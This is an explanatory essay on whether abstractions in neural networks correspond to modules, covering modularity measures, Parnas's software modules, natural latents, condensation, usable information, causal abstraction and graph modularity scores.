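# Modularity and abstraction in neural networks: whether abstractions are information-processing modules

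## What does it mean to say that abstractions are modules?

A module, such as the heart in a body, is a part of a system whose elements interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. An abstraction is a summary of something that keeps only the information that matters elsewhere, as a street map does for a city. In 2022, a small team of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed that modules and abstractions may be the same thing inside brains and artificial neural networks. The strength of this claim depends on how one defines a module and an abstraction in a network.

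### Neurons, directions and subspaces

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through many simple calculations done by units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and applies a rule to the sum to get a single number, its activation. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its numbers from the layer before. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit the examples. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, a trained network doesn't come with a plan of its parts.

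A layer's activations together define a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call any weighted combination of a layer's neurons a "direction". They argue that features, the properties of the input that a network represents, correspond to directions, which may or may not coincide with single neurons. A subspace is a set of directions, such as those that lie along a flat sheet in a room.

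A layer can keep two quantities separate along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The activation of the first equals the dog-likeness of a picture plus its brightness, and the activation of the second equals dog-likeness minus brightness. Neither neuron responds to dogs alone, but half the sum of the two activations equals dog-likeness, and half their difference equals brightness.

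### Modules in the wiring and modules in the computation

People have a separate heart and liver, and a doctor can treat one without rebuilding the other. The nearest counterpart in a network is a pair of sub-networks with dense connections inside each and sparse connections between them. This is structural modularity, a property of the wiring. Functional modularity is a property of the computation: different functions depend on separable parts, which an experimenter can impair one at a time. (Both senses are looser than that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose modules also work without access to what the rest of the mind knows.)

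A network's wiring is a poor guide to what its parts compute. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that, in a hand-crafted example, every measure of functional modularity rose steadily with structural modularity, but only a very high degree of structural modularity ensured functional modularity. A network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. A biologist who finds moderately separate clusters in a wiring diagram therefore cannot conclude that the clusters do different jobs.

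The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then looked for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function 1 but spares function 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. Neuroscientists apply this standard to patients with brain damage. One of their pairs of tasks shares no computation. In one task the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Their score rewards selective damage and penalises collateral damage. In networks with a smooth activation rule called tanh, the score was 0.00 when they switched off groups of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they rotated the activation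 space first and switched off subspaces, and to 0.47 when they used a more flexible linear transformation. Networks with a different activation rule, softplus, scored 0.59 even when they switched off groups of neurons.

So a module need not be a group of neurons, and the 2022 team was considering a definition in terms of subspaces. This wider definition is useful because it makes modules easier to find, but it may be too broad. A single direction is a subspace, so if every subspace counted as a module, every feature that lies along a direction would be a module, and the conjecture would be true by definition. The conjecture is an empirical claim only if a module must also pass some further test, such as double dissociation or weak interaction with the rest of the network.

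### Abstractions, and the case of software

In *Public Static*, a 2020 essay, John Wentworth describes abstraction as throwing away information about a system while still being able to answer some questions about it reliably. A street map of New York omits potholes, power lines and the fronts of buildings, but a reader can still use it to work out how far away the park is. A good candidate for an abstraction in a neural network is a neuron that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The neuron responds to dog heads whichever way they face, so its activation carries information about whether a dog's head is present but not about its pose.

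For Wentworth, an abstraction usually keeps the information that is relevant to things far away, since noise along the way wipes out the fine detail. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because only the numbers affect what appears on the screen. Later work formalized this idea as a mathematical object called the natural latent.

Software is the familiar example of the link between modules and abstractions. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divides a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The program reads lines of text, forms every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the back, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order. The first division follows the steps of the processing: input, shifting, alphabetising and output. Several modules work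 directly on the stored text, so their code depends on how the characters are stored in memory, four to a machine word. If a programmer changes that format, every module has to change. In the second division, each module hides a design decision from the others. One module handles storage, and the rest get characters from it through function calls, so changing the format affects only that module.

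A module's interface is the part that other modules can access, and Parnas wants it to reveal as little as possible. He criticizes his own design for revealing too much. The interface of the shifting module fixed the order of the shifted lines, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out versions of the program that would produce the lines already in alphabetical order. An interface that carries exactly what the rest of the program needs fits the definition of an abstraction almost word for word. *Public Static* treats software interfaces as a special case called exact abstraction, in which a function's internal variables have no further bearing on anything outside it once its inputs and outputs are known.

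Parnas himself points out a limit of the comparison. For him, a module is a responsibility assigned to a programmer. Two programs divided into quite different modules could be identical once assembled into runnable code, because the boundaries exist in the representations people use to change and understand the program. A trained network exists only in its runnable form. The software case shows that modules and abstractions can correspond closely, but it does not show that someone with only the weights could recover either.

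### The conjecture of 2022

The team formed at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as mentor, and continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its series of posts, *Selection Theorems*, is about how to measure modularity and which pressures produce it. The series starts from a puzzle in Wentworth's earlier post, *Evolution of Modularity*. Biological evolution produces organisms with distinct organs, but genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by varying and selecting designs, produce designs with no clear separation into parts. Biological evolution must therefore include some pressure towards modularity that genetic algorithms lack.

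The team suggested that the abstractions used by brains and neural networks may "in some sense literally be information processing ...". It called this "a pretty naïve guess" and said the real correspondence could well be more complicated. The suggestion was part of an argument that a better measure of modularity would track the flow of information rather than the wiring, because optimisation seems to favour something informational that only correlates with modular wiring.

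The guess rested on three indirect hints, which are reasons to look for a correspondence between abstractions and modules but fairly weak evidence that one exists. First, Kashtan and Alon had evolved circuits that became modular when the goal kept changing in a modular way, although the team's own attempt to reproduce the effect in small neural networks had mostly failed. Second, the team saw a link between modularity and generality. An optimiser with perfect information about one fixed task tends to produce a finely tuned system with entangled parts, whereas a system that has to handle unforeseen but natural changes seems to do better with separate parts, and a major use of abstractions is to handle new cases. Third, people explain tasks as if they came in named pieces. Someone who teaches another person to tell cats from dogs will talk about whiskers and the shape of the face.

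### Three versions of the claim

Read literally, the conjecture that abstractions are modules equates two different kinds of thing. A module is a mechanism with parts and a location, in the wiring or in the space of activations, and an experimenter can damage it. An abstraction is a content, something that a state of the system is about. Different mechanisms can have the same content, as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both represent temperature. One mechanism can also have several contents. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible feature in common. If contents and mechanisms don't match one to one, abstractions and modules cannot be strictly identical. The conjecture must instead mean that they correspond more or less closely, and there are at least three candidates for this correspondence.

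The dog-recognising part of InceptionV1 shows how they differ. The network has to tell apart more than a hundred kinds of dog. Olah and colleagues traced how it detects dog heads and found two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them, and then converge on neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

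On the identity version, each abstraction has its own module, and "dog head" corresponds to this whole group of neurons, including both pathways and the neurons where they join. If so, the group should interact mainly within itself, and damaging it should remove the recognition of dog heads and little else. On the interface version, the group is the module and "dog head" is only the summary it passes on, much as in Parnas's program. The pathways inside carry information about the snout, the fur and the direction of the head, while later layers receive a signal that a dog's head is present. On the shared-cause version, the module and the abstraction are separate things with a common cause. Eyes, snouts and fur regularly appear together in photographs of dogs, and they vary separately from the wheels and windows of cars. Training on such photographs might favour both a compact group of neurons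 and a compact summary, so that the two tend to occur together, although a network could have one without the other.

The same result can therefore support one version of the claim and count against another. Suppose an experimenter showed that the direction of the head is present inside the group and absent from its output. The interface version predicts this. The result is awkward for the identity version, since the module would then contain more than the abstraction does, though a defender could answer that the pathways are only how the module computes its one result. Or suppose that later layers contain a clear dog signal carried by neurons that also have other functions. Something close to this happens with cars. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above, and in the next layer the car feature is spread over neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.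 Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. It is a counterexample to the identity version if modules are groups of neurons, but much weaker evidence against it if modules can be subspaces.

The team's writing gives some support to each reading. Its use of "literally" suggests identity. Elsewhere the team says that low-dimensional summaries of the environment correspond to the interfaces between parts of the environment that can change separately, which applies the interface reading to the world outside the network. The team's interest in what optimisation favours fits the shared-cause reading.

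### Counting information in bits

Two of the definitions above speak of "information" and "interaction", and information theory supplies units for both. The entropy of a signal is the average uncertainty that its value resolves. If the signal takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. The team's example is a neuron that reacts only to whether its incoming signal is above zero. If that happens for 5 inputs out of 10, the signal carries 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If it happens for 9 out of 10, the signal carries −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, because anyone who guessed "above zero" every time would usually be right. A signal that is above zero for every input carries nothing. How many numbers pass along the connection, and to how many decimal places, makes no difference.

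Mutual information measures how many bits one variable tells about another:

I(B;C) = Σ p(b,c) log₂ [ p(b,c) / (p(b) p(c)) ].

It is zero when B and C are independent. When C is an exact copy of B, it equals the entropy of B.

An idealised dog detector shows how an abstraction can be measured in bits. Half of the pictures it sees contain no dog, a quarter contain a dog facing left, and a quarter contain a dog facing right. The entropy of these three cases is 1.5 bits, and pathways that distinguish all three carry the full 1.5 bits. A neuron that is on only when there is a dog, whichever way it faces, has 1 bit of mutual information with the three cases. The missing half bit is which way the dog faces. On the interface version of the claim, the abstraction is the 1 bit, and the missing half bit measures how much the module hides. Real networks are harder to measure this way, partly because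 two parts can share information without either sending anything to the other.

### Why the question matters for interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Neurons with several meanings are a major obstacle. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider one by one. Another obstacle is that researchers who search for a particular concept have to think of it first, and a network may use concepts that no one has thought of.

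If the identity version held, a procedure that divided a network by its internal exchange of information, without a list of concepts, would return parts that each stood for a concept. People would then only have to work out which one. The team hoped that an agent's goals might be such a part, which developers could locate and hold fixed while the rest of the system went on learning, though it doubted that this would work as described. If the interface version held, the same procedure would still help, but the concepts would be in the information passed between the parts, and someone who examined only the interior of a module could mistake its intermediate steps for its result. Modules would be least useful under the shared-cause version, because they would only show where concepts are likely to be, and a search limited to modules would miss any concepts that the network had formed without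 one.

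## Why might abstraction be an information-theoretic concept?

To test whether abstractions correspond to modules, we need a definition of abstraction that doesn't already mention modules. Information theory is a good place to look for one because its quantities depend only on which values occur together and how often. A definition in these terms applies equally to a gas, a sentence and a layer of neurons, and it doesn't specify what kind of mechanism holds the abstraction.

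### Information at a distance

Wentworth's idea that an abstraction keeps what matters far away becomes a formal condition in his essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Divide the world into variables, and decide for each variable X which others count as nearby. A function f(X) is a good summary of X if, for every variable Y that is not nearby,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

If a summary f(X) has the same mutual information with Y as X has, someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows all of X. For example, an astronomer who predicts the path of the sun can treat every other star as a point mass, because the way mass is spread inside a distant star makes almost no difference to the sun. Similarly, on a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the streets a driver takes through the Bay Area affect the route within Los Angeles only through the choice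 of highway and the time of arrival.

Many functions meet the condition, including the one that returns X unchanged, so the essay suggests looking for the summary that contains the least information, though it notes that this summary may not take the least computation. The essay also gives a version of the condition for planning instead of prediction, in which the summary must still work when someone sets X to a chosen value. For example, any two routes through the Bay Area that reach the same highway by noon must have the same consequences in Los Angeles.

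In the slides for a talk that shares the essay's title, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth adds the empirical claim that one can choose chunks of the world whose summaries have few dimensions. One example lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly variables vary together along each independent direction. The largest is about 598,000, the next is 121 and the third is 0.19, so a single number can summarize most of the joint variation. The slides also state the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones.

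The condition alone does not explain why minds should converge, because it does not specify which variables count as nearby. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes a good abstraction as information that appears in many places at once. For example, one can estimate how fast a gear turns from any small patch of its metal, then use that speed to predict the motion of every other patch. The post sketches a proof that this is equivalent to information at a distance, and redundancy became half of the later definition.

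### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents who make the same predictions must also have the same latent variables. Their definition of a natural latent involves two observables X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas, and a latent Λ, such as the gas's temperature. The definition has two conditions.

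Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observables have in common:

P(X₁, X₂, Λ) = P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

An observer who knows the temperature of the gas learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the positions and speeds of the molecules in the other. If the condition holds only roughly, the error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known.

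Redundancy means that each observable is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here H(Λ|X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₁ is known. In the approximate version, each of these quantities can be at most a small error ε. Temperature meets the condition because measuring either chunk gives nearly the same value.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. It must contain enough information to mediate between the parts, but not so much that it can't be recovered from each one. For example, the full list of molecular positions in the first chunk mediates perfectly but can't be recovered from the second chunk.

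Theorem 1 in the paper connects the two conditions. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each of X₁ and X₂ alone determines another latent, Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, any information common to both observables has to go through Λ, and Λ′ is common to both. In the exact case, redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about it, so H(Λ′|Λ) = 0. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

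Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate case with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches of flips. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority result of the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits and comes mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's majority result to within about 0.12 bits. Such error bounds matter because exact natural latents are rare in practice. Wentworth conceded, in a reply to *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his earlier results to finite approximations.

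A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest latent that each observable determines, because it contains all the information in every other such latent. Any two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other.

This leads to the theorem on translatability. Alice and Bob each have a model of X₁ and X₂. Both models give the same probabilities to these observables, and each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but the latents may differ. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" direction is Theorem 1. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could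 also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem is a good reason to think that abstraction is at least partly information-theoretic. Its conditions involve only probabilities, not how Alice or Bob works inside, yet they determine when the two must share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect, on intuitive grounds, that systems with limited bandwidth will often come to represent natural latents, but getting from natural latents in the world to the channels of a network requires a separate argument.

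### A hidden bit and noisy sensors

Much depends on the size of the observables. For example, suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and several sensors report it. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others.

If the observables are two single readings, the hidden bit mediates between them exactly, because the errors are independent. But redundancy fails, because one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, nearly half of the original 1 bit.

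With two batches of 11 readings each, the majority in a batch is wrong only if at least six of its sensors err, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Seeing one batch therefore leaves less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. This makes the bit very nearly a natural latent over the two batches, so by Theorem 1 any other variable that mediates between them determines it to within 0.008 bits.

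Suppose that Alice's latent is the hidden bit and Bob uses the first observable as his. If each observable is a single reading, a guess at Alice's latent from Bob's is wrong one time in ten, but if each is a batch of readings, the guess is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same kind of grouping for 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The error bound they prove grows with the number of observables, so treating the rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observables.

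### Condensation

A natural latent summarises a single set of observables, but most concepts overlap. A page of text has a topic that affects every word, sentences that each affect a few words, and accidents of wording that affect only one. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) is a theory of how to organise many latents at once. *Condensation and Relevance* explains the name by contrasting condensation with compression. A compressed file blends all its information, so a reader usually has to unpack the whole file to learn anything. A condensed description keeps the information in separate pieces, so a reader needs only a few of them to answer a typical question.

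Each latent in the theory has a scope, which is the set of observables that need it. The latents whose scope includes an observable must together be enough to rebuild that observable. A question picks out a set S of observables, and anyone who answers it reads every latent whose scope overlaps S. The cost of the answer is the conditioned score:

score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose scope is larger than A and contains A),

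where Y_A is the latent with scope A and the sum runs over every scope A that overlaps S. Each latent thus costs only what it adds to the more general latents above it. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the observables in S. If the two are equal for every possible question, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary Condensation* gives an example with three words. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools). The topic carries 1 bit of information, and each word adds 1 more. The table shows how many bits each of three ways of storing the three words takes.

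| Question about | Entropy of the answer | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, for all three words | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement with the topic at its proper scope never encodes the same bit twice. In the last column, the topic is a good latent in the wrong place, so the arrangement does worse on questions that involve word 1 together with other words.

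Gillen and Chiang (2026) compare models of a richer example, with 36 points on a plane in four clusters that form two groups. Points scatter independently around their cluster's centre, the centres within a group lie close together, and all the clusters have the same shape. One model generates each point from all the points before it. It scores perfectly on a question about all 36 points but poorly on a question about a few late points, because the answer needs all the earlier ones. A model that produces the whole picture from one block of random numbers, as many image generators do, also does poorly on questions about a few points. The model that does well on most questions has latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the common shape, and it attaches the remaining noise to single points. A person describing the data would probably choose similar variables. The model's score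 is not quite perfect, because a few points don't determine a cluster's centre exactly.

Eisenstat's main result is an agreement theorem about any two perfect condensations of the same observables. For every scope A, the latents in one condensation whose scopes equal or contain A determine the other's latent at A. The two condensations may distribute information differently between levels, but they hold the same information at or above each scope. An approximate version covers condensations whose scores are good but not perfect.

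Gillen and Chiang show that the theory contains natural latents as a special case. To build a condensation from a natural latent, one stores the latent at the scope of all the observables and each observable at its own scope. The excess of the score over the entropy then consists of the two errors from the definition of a natural latent. With the noisy sensors, for example, a question about a single reading takes 1.469 bits, 1 for the hidden bit and 0.469 for the sensor's error, although the reading contains only 1 bit. The excess of 0.469 bits equals the redundancy error. For a question about a batch of 11 readings, the excess is below 0.004 bits. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* finds a similar split for condensations in general. One part of the excess is dependence between latents that the hierarchy of scopes does not explain, and the other is the uncertainty that remains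 about the latents given the observables.

One can also turn a condensation into a natural latent by bundling all the latents that contribute to more than one of the chosen observables. The bundle satisfies a weaker form of redundancy, in which an observer can recover it from the remaining observables when any one is left out, though perhaps not from each observable alone.

Perfect condensations are rare. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat proposes a relaxed form, almost perfect condensation, in which a large enough set of observables within a latent's scope must be sufficient to recover it. The hidden bit would qualify, since 11 readings are sufficient even though one is not. If the scopes also differ enough from each other, two such condensations should have latents that match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat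 says his worked example, in which each observation is the sum of a few rolls of biased dice, is artificial, and he would like better ones. The relaxed condition can fail even in ordinary scenes. A picture of a tree might have one latent for the position of the whole tree and others for its branches. If a branch is nearly as large as the tree, an observer who sees everything except that branch may be unable to recover the latent for the tree.

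*Elementary Condensation* also applied the score to features from data and trained networks. It compared features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that describes activations with only a few active features at a time), principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation) and random directions. On synthetic data with seven known shared concepts, each present 15% of the time, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did best when its features were active on 15% of the inputs, a figure it had not been given. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again scored highest, followed by PCA and then random directions. PCA scored highest on a task in which the language model GPT-2 small had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated. The comparison allowed four yes-or-no features, and four broad splits encode more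 of a 50-way choice than four features that each pick out one word. The score therefore seems to measure how well the form of the features fits the form of the shared information. The experiment did not test the subject of the theorem, which is whether two good sets of features agree.

### Information that is too hard to extract

Entropy doesn't measure how much computation is needed to use information. Suppose that two files contain the same long message, each encrypted with a different public key, which anyone may know but which can't decrypt the message. Only one message fits each file and its key, so redundancy holds exactly. If the random padding in the two files is independent, mediation holds too, and the message is an exact natural latent over the two files. Yet nobody without the private keys could extract it in any practical amount of time, and no brain or network would form it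 as a concept. A milder version of this problem arises with photographs. The pixels already contain all the information that a network's dog detector can get about whether there is a dog, so measuring information in bits doesn't capture how the detector makes that information easier to use.

Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure, usable information, that takes account of this difficulty. One first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. For each case, take −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct answer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of this quantity that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average for predictors that see nothing. The usable information is

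I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be much lower if V is a smaller family. For example, let X be two independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. X and Y have 1 bit of mutual information, but a linear classifier can use none of it, because the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50% every time. A hidden layer that computes Y and passes it on raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1.

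This deals with the encrypted message, which contains no usable information for any realistic family of predictors. But the theorems no longer follow. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the rule that processing two variables separately cannot increase the information they share, and the hidden layer shows that processing can increase usable information. Bob's latent may determine Alice's through a function that Bob could never compute. Condensation has the same gap, since its score counts the bits that someone has to read but ignores the effort of rebuilding the observables from them. Usable information is probably closer to what people mean by an abstraction in a network, but the theorems guarantee agreement between minds only under the cruder measure, Shannon information.

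### Summaries for different purposes

The street map in *Public Static* is useless to an engineer who has to find the water mains. If every abstraction depends on a purpose in this way, it may seem impossible to define one by counting bits.

The usual reply is to make the purpose a variable. In the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, one has data X and a variable of interest Y, and looks for a summary T of X that minimises

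I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The information the summary keeps about X, I(X;T), counts against it, the information it provides about Y, I(T;Y), counts in its favour, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. For the idealised dog detector, a summary that keeps all three cases holds 1.5 bits about X, and one that records only "dog" or "no dog" holds 1 bit. If Y is whether there is a dog, both provide 1 bit about Y, so the shorter summary is better by half a bit. If Y also includes which way the dog faces, the longer summary provides 1.5 bits about Y and is better for any β above 1. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) takes a similar approach with a "query" in place of Y, and shows that optimising its objective tends to maximise the mutual information between the query and the summary.

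Condensation treats purposes as a whole set of questions. A perfect condensation uses as little information as possible for every combination of observables, so it doesn't matter which questions come up most often. Purpose still matters in the choice of observables, because a description of New York with no variable for pipes will never produce a concept of a water main.

The objection is therefore right that something is an abstraction only in relation to something else, but this is compatible with an information-theoretic definition. It is mainly a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires some summaries to be useful for many purposes. The speed of a gear is plausibly one of these, since it helps predict the motion of every patch of the metal and of everything the gear drives. How many human concepts are like that is an empirical question. For a trained network, the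 training task determines much of Y, so two networks trained on different tasks could have different abstractions without either being wrong.

### Abstractions of computations

Another worry is that a network may contain information that it never uses. For example, a program that adds three numbers might store b + c and then add a to get its output, while also storing a + b in a place that no later step reads. That stored value carries complete information about a + b, but the program doesn't use it to compute the output.

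Causal abstraction is a relation between two computations that captures the difference. It needs a detailed model, a simpler model, and a map that translates the states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if interventions agree: someone who sets a part of the detailed model to a value and then translates the result gets the same answer as someone who sets the corresponding variable in the simpler model. Let a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, and take the simple model "P = a + b, output = P + c", with P corresponding to the stored value of a + b. Setting P to 10 gives an output of 14 in the simple model. Setting the stored value to 10 in the program leaves the output at 9, so the model is not a causal abstraction of the program. The model "Q = b + c, output = a + Q" does pass, because setting Q to 10 gives 12 in both. (In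 real networks a pass can mean less than it seems to, because a very flexible map can make interventions agree too easily.)

Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, has proposed a related way to study how one can simplify a computation. He describes a computation by its possible memory states and a function f that takes each state to the next one. An abstraction is a map A from these states to simpler states. To be consistent, it needs a function f′ on the simpler states such that

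A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every state m.

Mathematicians draw this as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes, meaning that running a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then running a step. Suppose a counter adds 7 at every step. If A keeps only the last digit, the diagram commutes, since a number that ends in 2 always leads to a number that ends in 9. If A keeps only the tens digit, there is no f′, because 12 and 14 have the same tens digit but lead to 19 and 21, which don't. Consistency alone does not make an abstraction useful, since the diagram also commutes if A keeps everything or sends every state to the same value.

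Information theory can still measure how far a diagram is from commuting. H(A(f(m))|A(m)) is the uncertainty about the next simple state given only the current one. It is 0 for the last digit of the counter and 0.881 bits for the tens digit, if all last digits are equally likely. Jenner expects nearly all useful abstractions of neural networks to leak to some degree, and he thinks a full version of the framework will probably need probabilities.

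Causal abstraction is harder to describe in information-theoretic terms, because ordinary mutual information cannot distinguish a value that a program uses from an identical value that it ignores. The planning version of Wentworth's condition partly fixes this by requiring the summary to remain valid under interventions. Showing that a network has an abstraction therefore requires evidence about interventions as well as a measurement of information. This applies most directly to the interface version of the conjecture, in which one module passes the abstraction to another that uses it.

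Another difference is that Wentworth's abstractions summarise the world and might be found inside a network, while Jenner's are simplified descriptions of the network itself. Dividing a computation into submodules is a typical example. In Jenner's usage, a modular description of a network is an abstraction even if none of its modules represents anything people would recognise.

### What the theorems assume

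The agreement theorems apply only if a good latent exists, and often none does. An exact natural latent over two observables requires that some function of one always equals some function of the other, and that the observables are independent given that shared value. Two single readings of the hidden bit have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but all four combinations of readings can occur, so only constant functions always agree. Knowing a constant doesn't make the readings independent, so they have no exact natural latent. Perfect condensations can fail to exist as well. Suppose two coins land at random and someone places a third so that the number of heads is even. Any two of the coins are independent, so they have nothing in common to store at a wider scope. Storing each coin separately takes 3 bits, although all three together contain only 2.

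The theorems also assume that both agents divide what they observe in the same way, and the division can completely change which natural latents exist. In the earlier example, one neuron's activation is dog-likeness plus brightness, and the other's is dog-likeness minus brightness. Suppose dog-likeness and brightness are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they are the observables, they share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant. If the two activations are the observables, there is an exact natural latent of 1 bit, namely whether exactly one of dog-likeness and brightness is 1. Hardly anyone would count this as a concept, but it meets the definition. Both activations are odd when exactly one of the two quantities is 1 and even otherwise, so either activation reveals the bit. Once the bit is known, one of the activations is fixed, so the other gives no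 further information about it.

The choice of observables mattered for *Elementary Condensation*, which used word positions. Many children's stories begin with "once upon a time", so their openings share structure by position. The post also tested random stretches of text from the open web, each 12 tokens long, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. On these, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits over storing each token separately. The post suggests that dividing text into grammatical units such as phrases might work better.

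A trained network doesn't come divided into observables, and choosing a division is close to deciding what the network's parts are. If someone chose the parts because they gave good natural latents, it would be circular to then report that the parts matched the abstractions. To test whether they match, researchers need a way to find modules that does not depend on which latents the modules produce.

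## How can modules be defined by the information they exchange?

A researcher can look for modules by examining only the wiring, without deciding what the modules represent. The usual tool is a score called Q, which network scientists developed for graphs such as social networks. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Given a proposed division of the nodes into groups, Q compares the share of edges that fall inside the groups with the share expected by chance.

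### Scoring the wiring

Kehagias and Pitsoulis (2012), in *Bad Communities with High Modularity*, write the score as

Q = Σ [ e_k/m − (d_k/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of edges in the graph and e_k is the number inside group k. Every edge has two ends, so the graph has 2m ends, and d_k is the number of ends at nodes in group k. If edges joined ends at random, a group with half of the ends would contain about a quarter of the edges.

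Take two triangles with a single edge between them, which makes 7 edges and 14 ends. If each triangle is a group, 6 of the 7 edges lie inside groups and each group has 7 ends, so

Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36.

Putting all six nodes in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0. Moving one end of the bridge into the wrong group gives 0.12. To score a whole network, researchers search for the division with the highest Q.

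Kehagias and Pitsoulis used graphs that consist of separate chains to prove that the division with the highest Q can still be a poor one. Suppose one chain has 3 nodes and another has 101. The two chains are the obvious groups, but this division scores only 0.04, because one group has nearly all the edge ends. Cutting the long chain into ten roughly equal pieces scores 0.82, although the cuts could just as well be one node further along. In other graphs, the division with the highest Q instead merges groups that are plainly distinct.

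Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a different score, the normalised cut. They turned each trained network into a graph in which the neurons are nodes and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of an edge. The score is

n-cut = Σ W_k / vol_k,

where W_k is the total strength of the edges that leave group k and vol_k is the total strength of all the edge ends in the group. (A follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), puts a factor of ½ in front.) Low values mean clear groups. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7.

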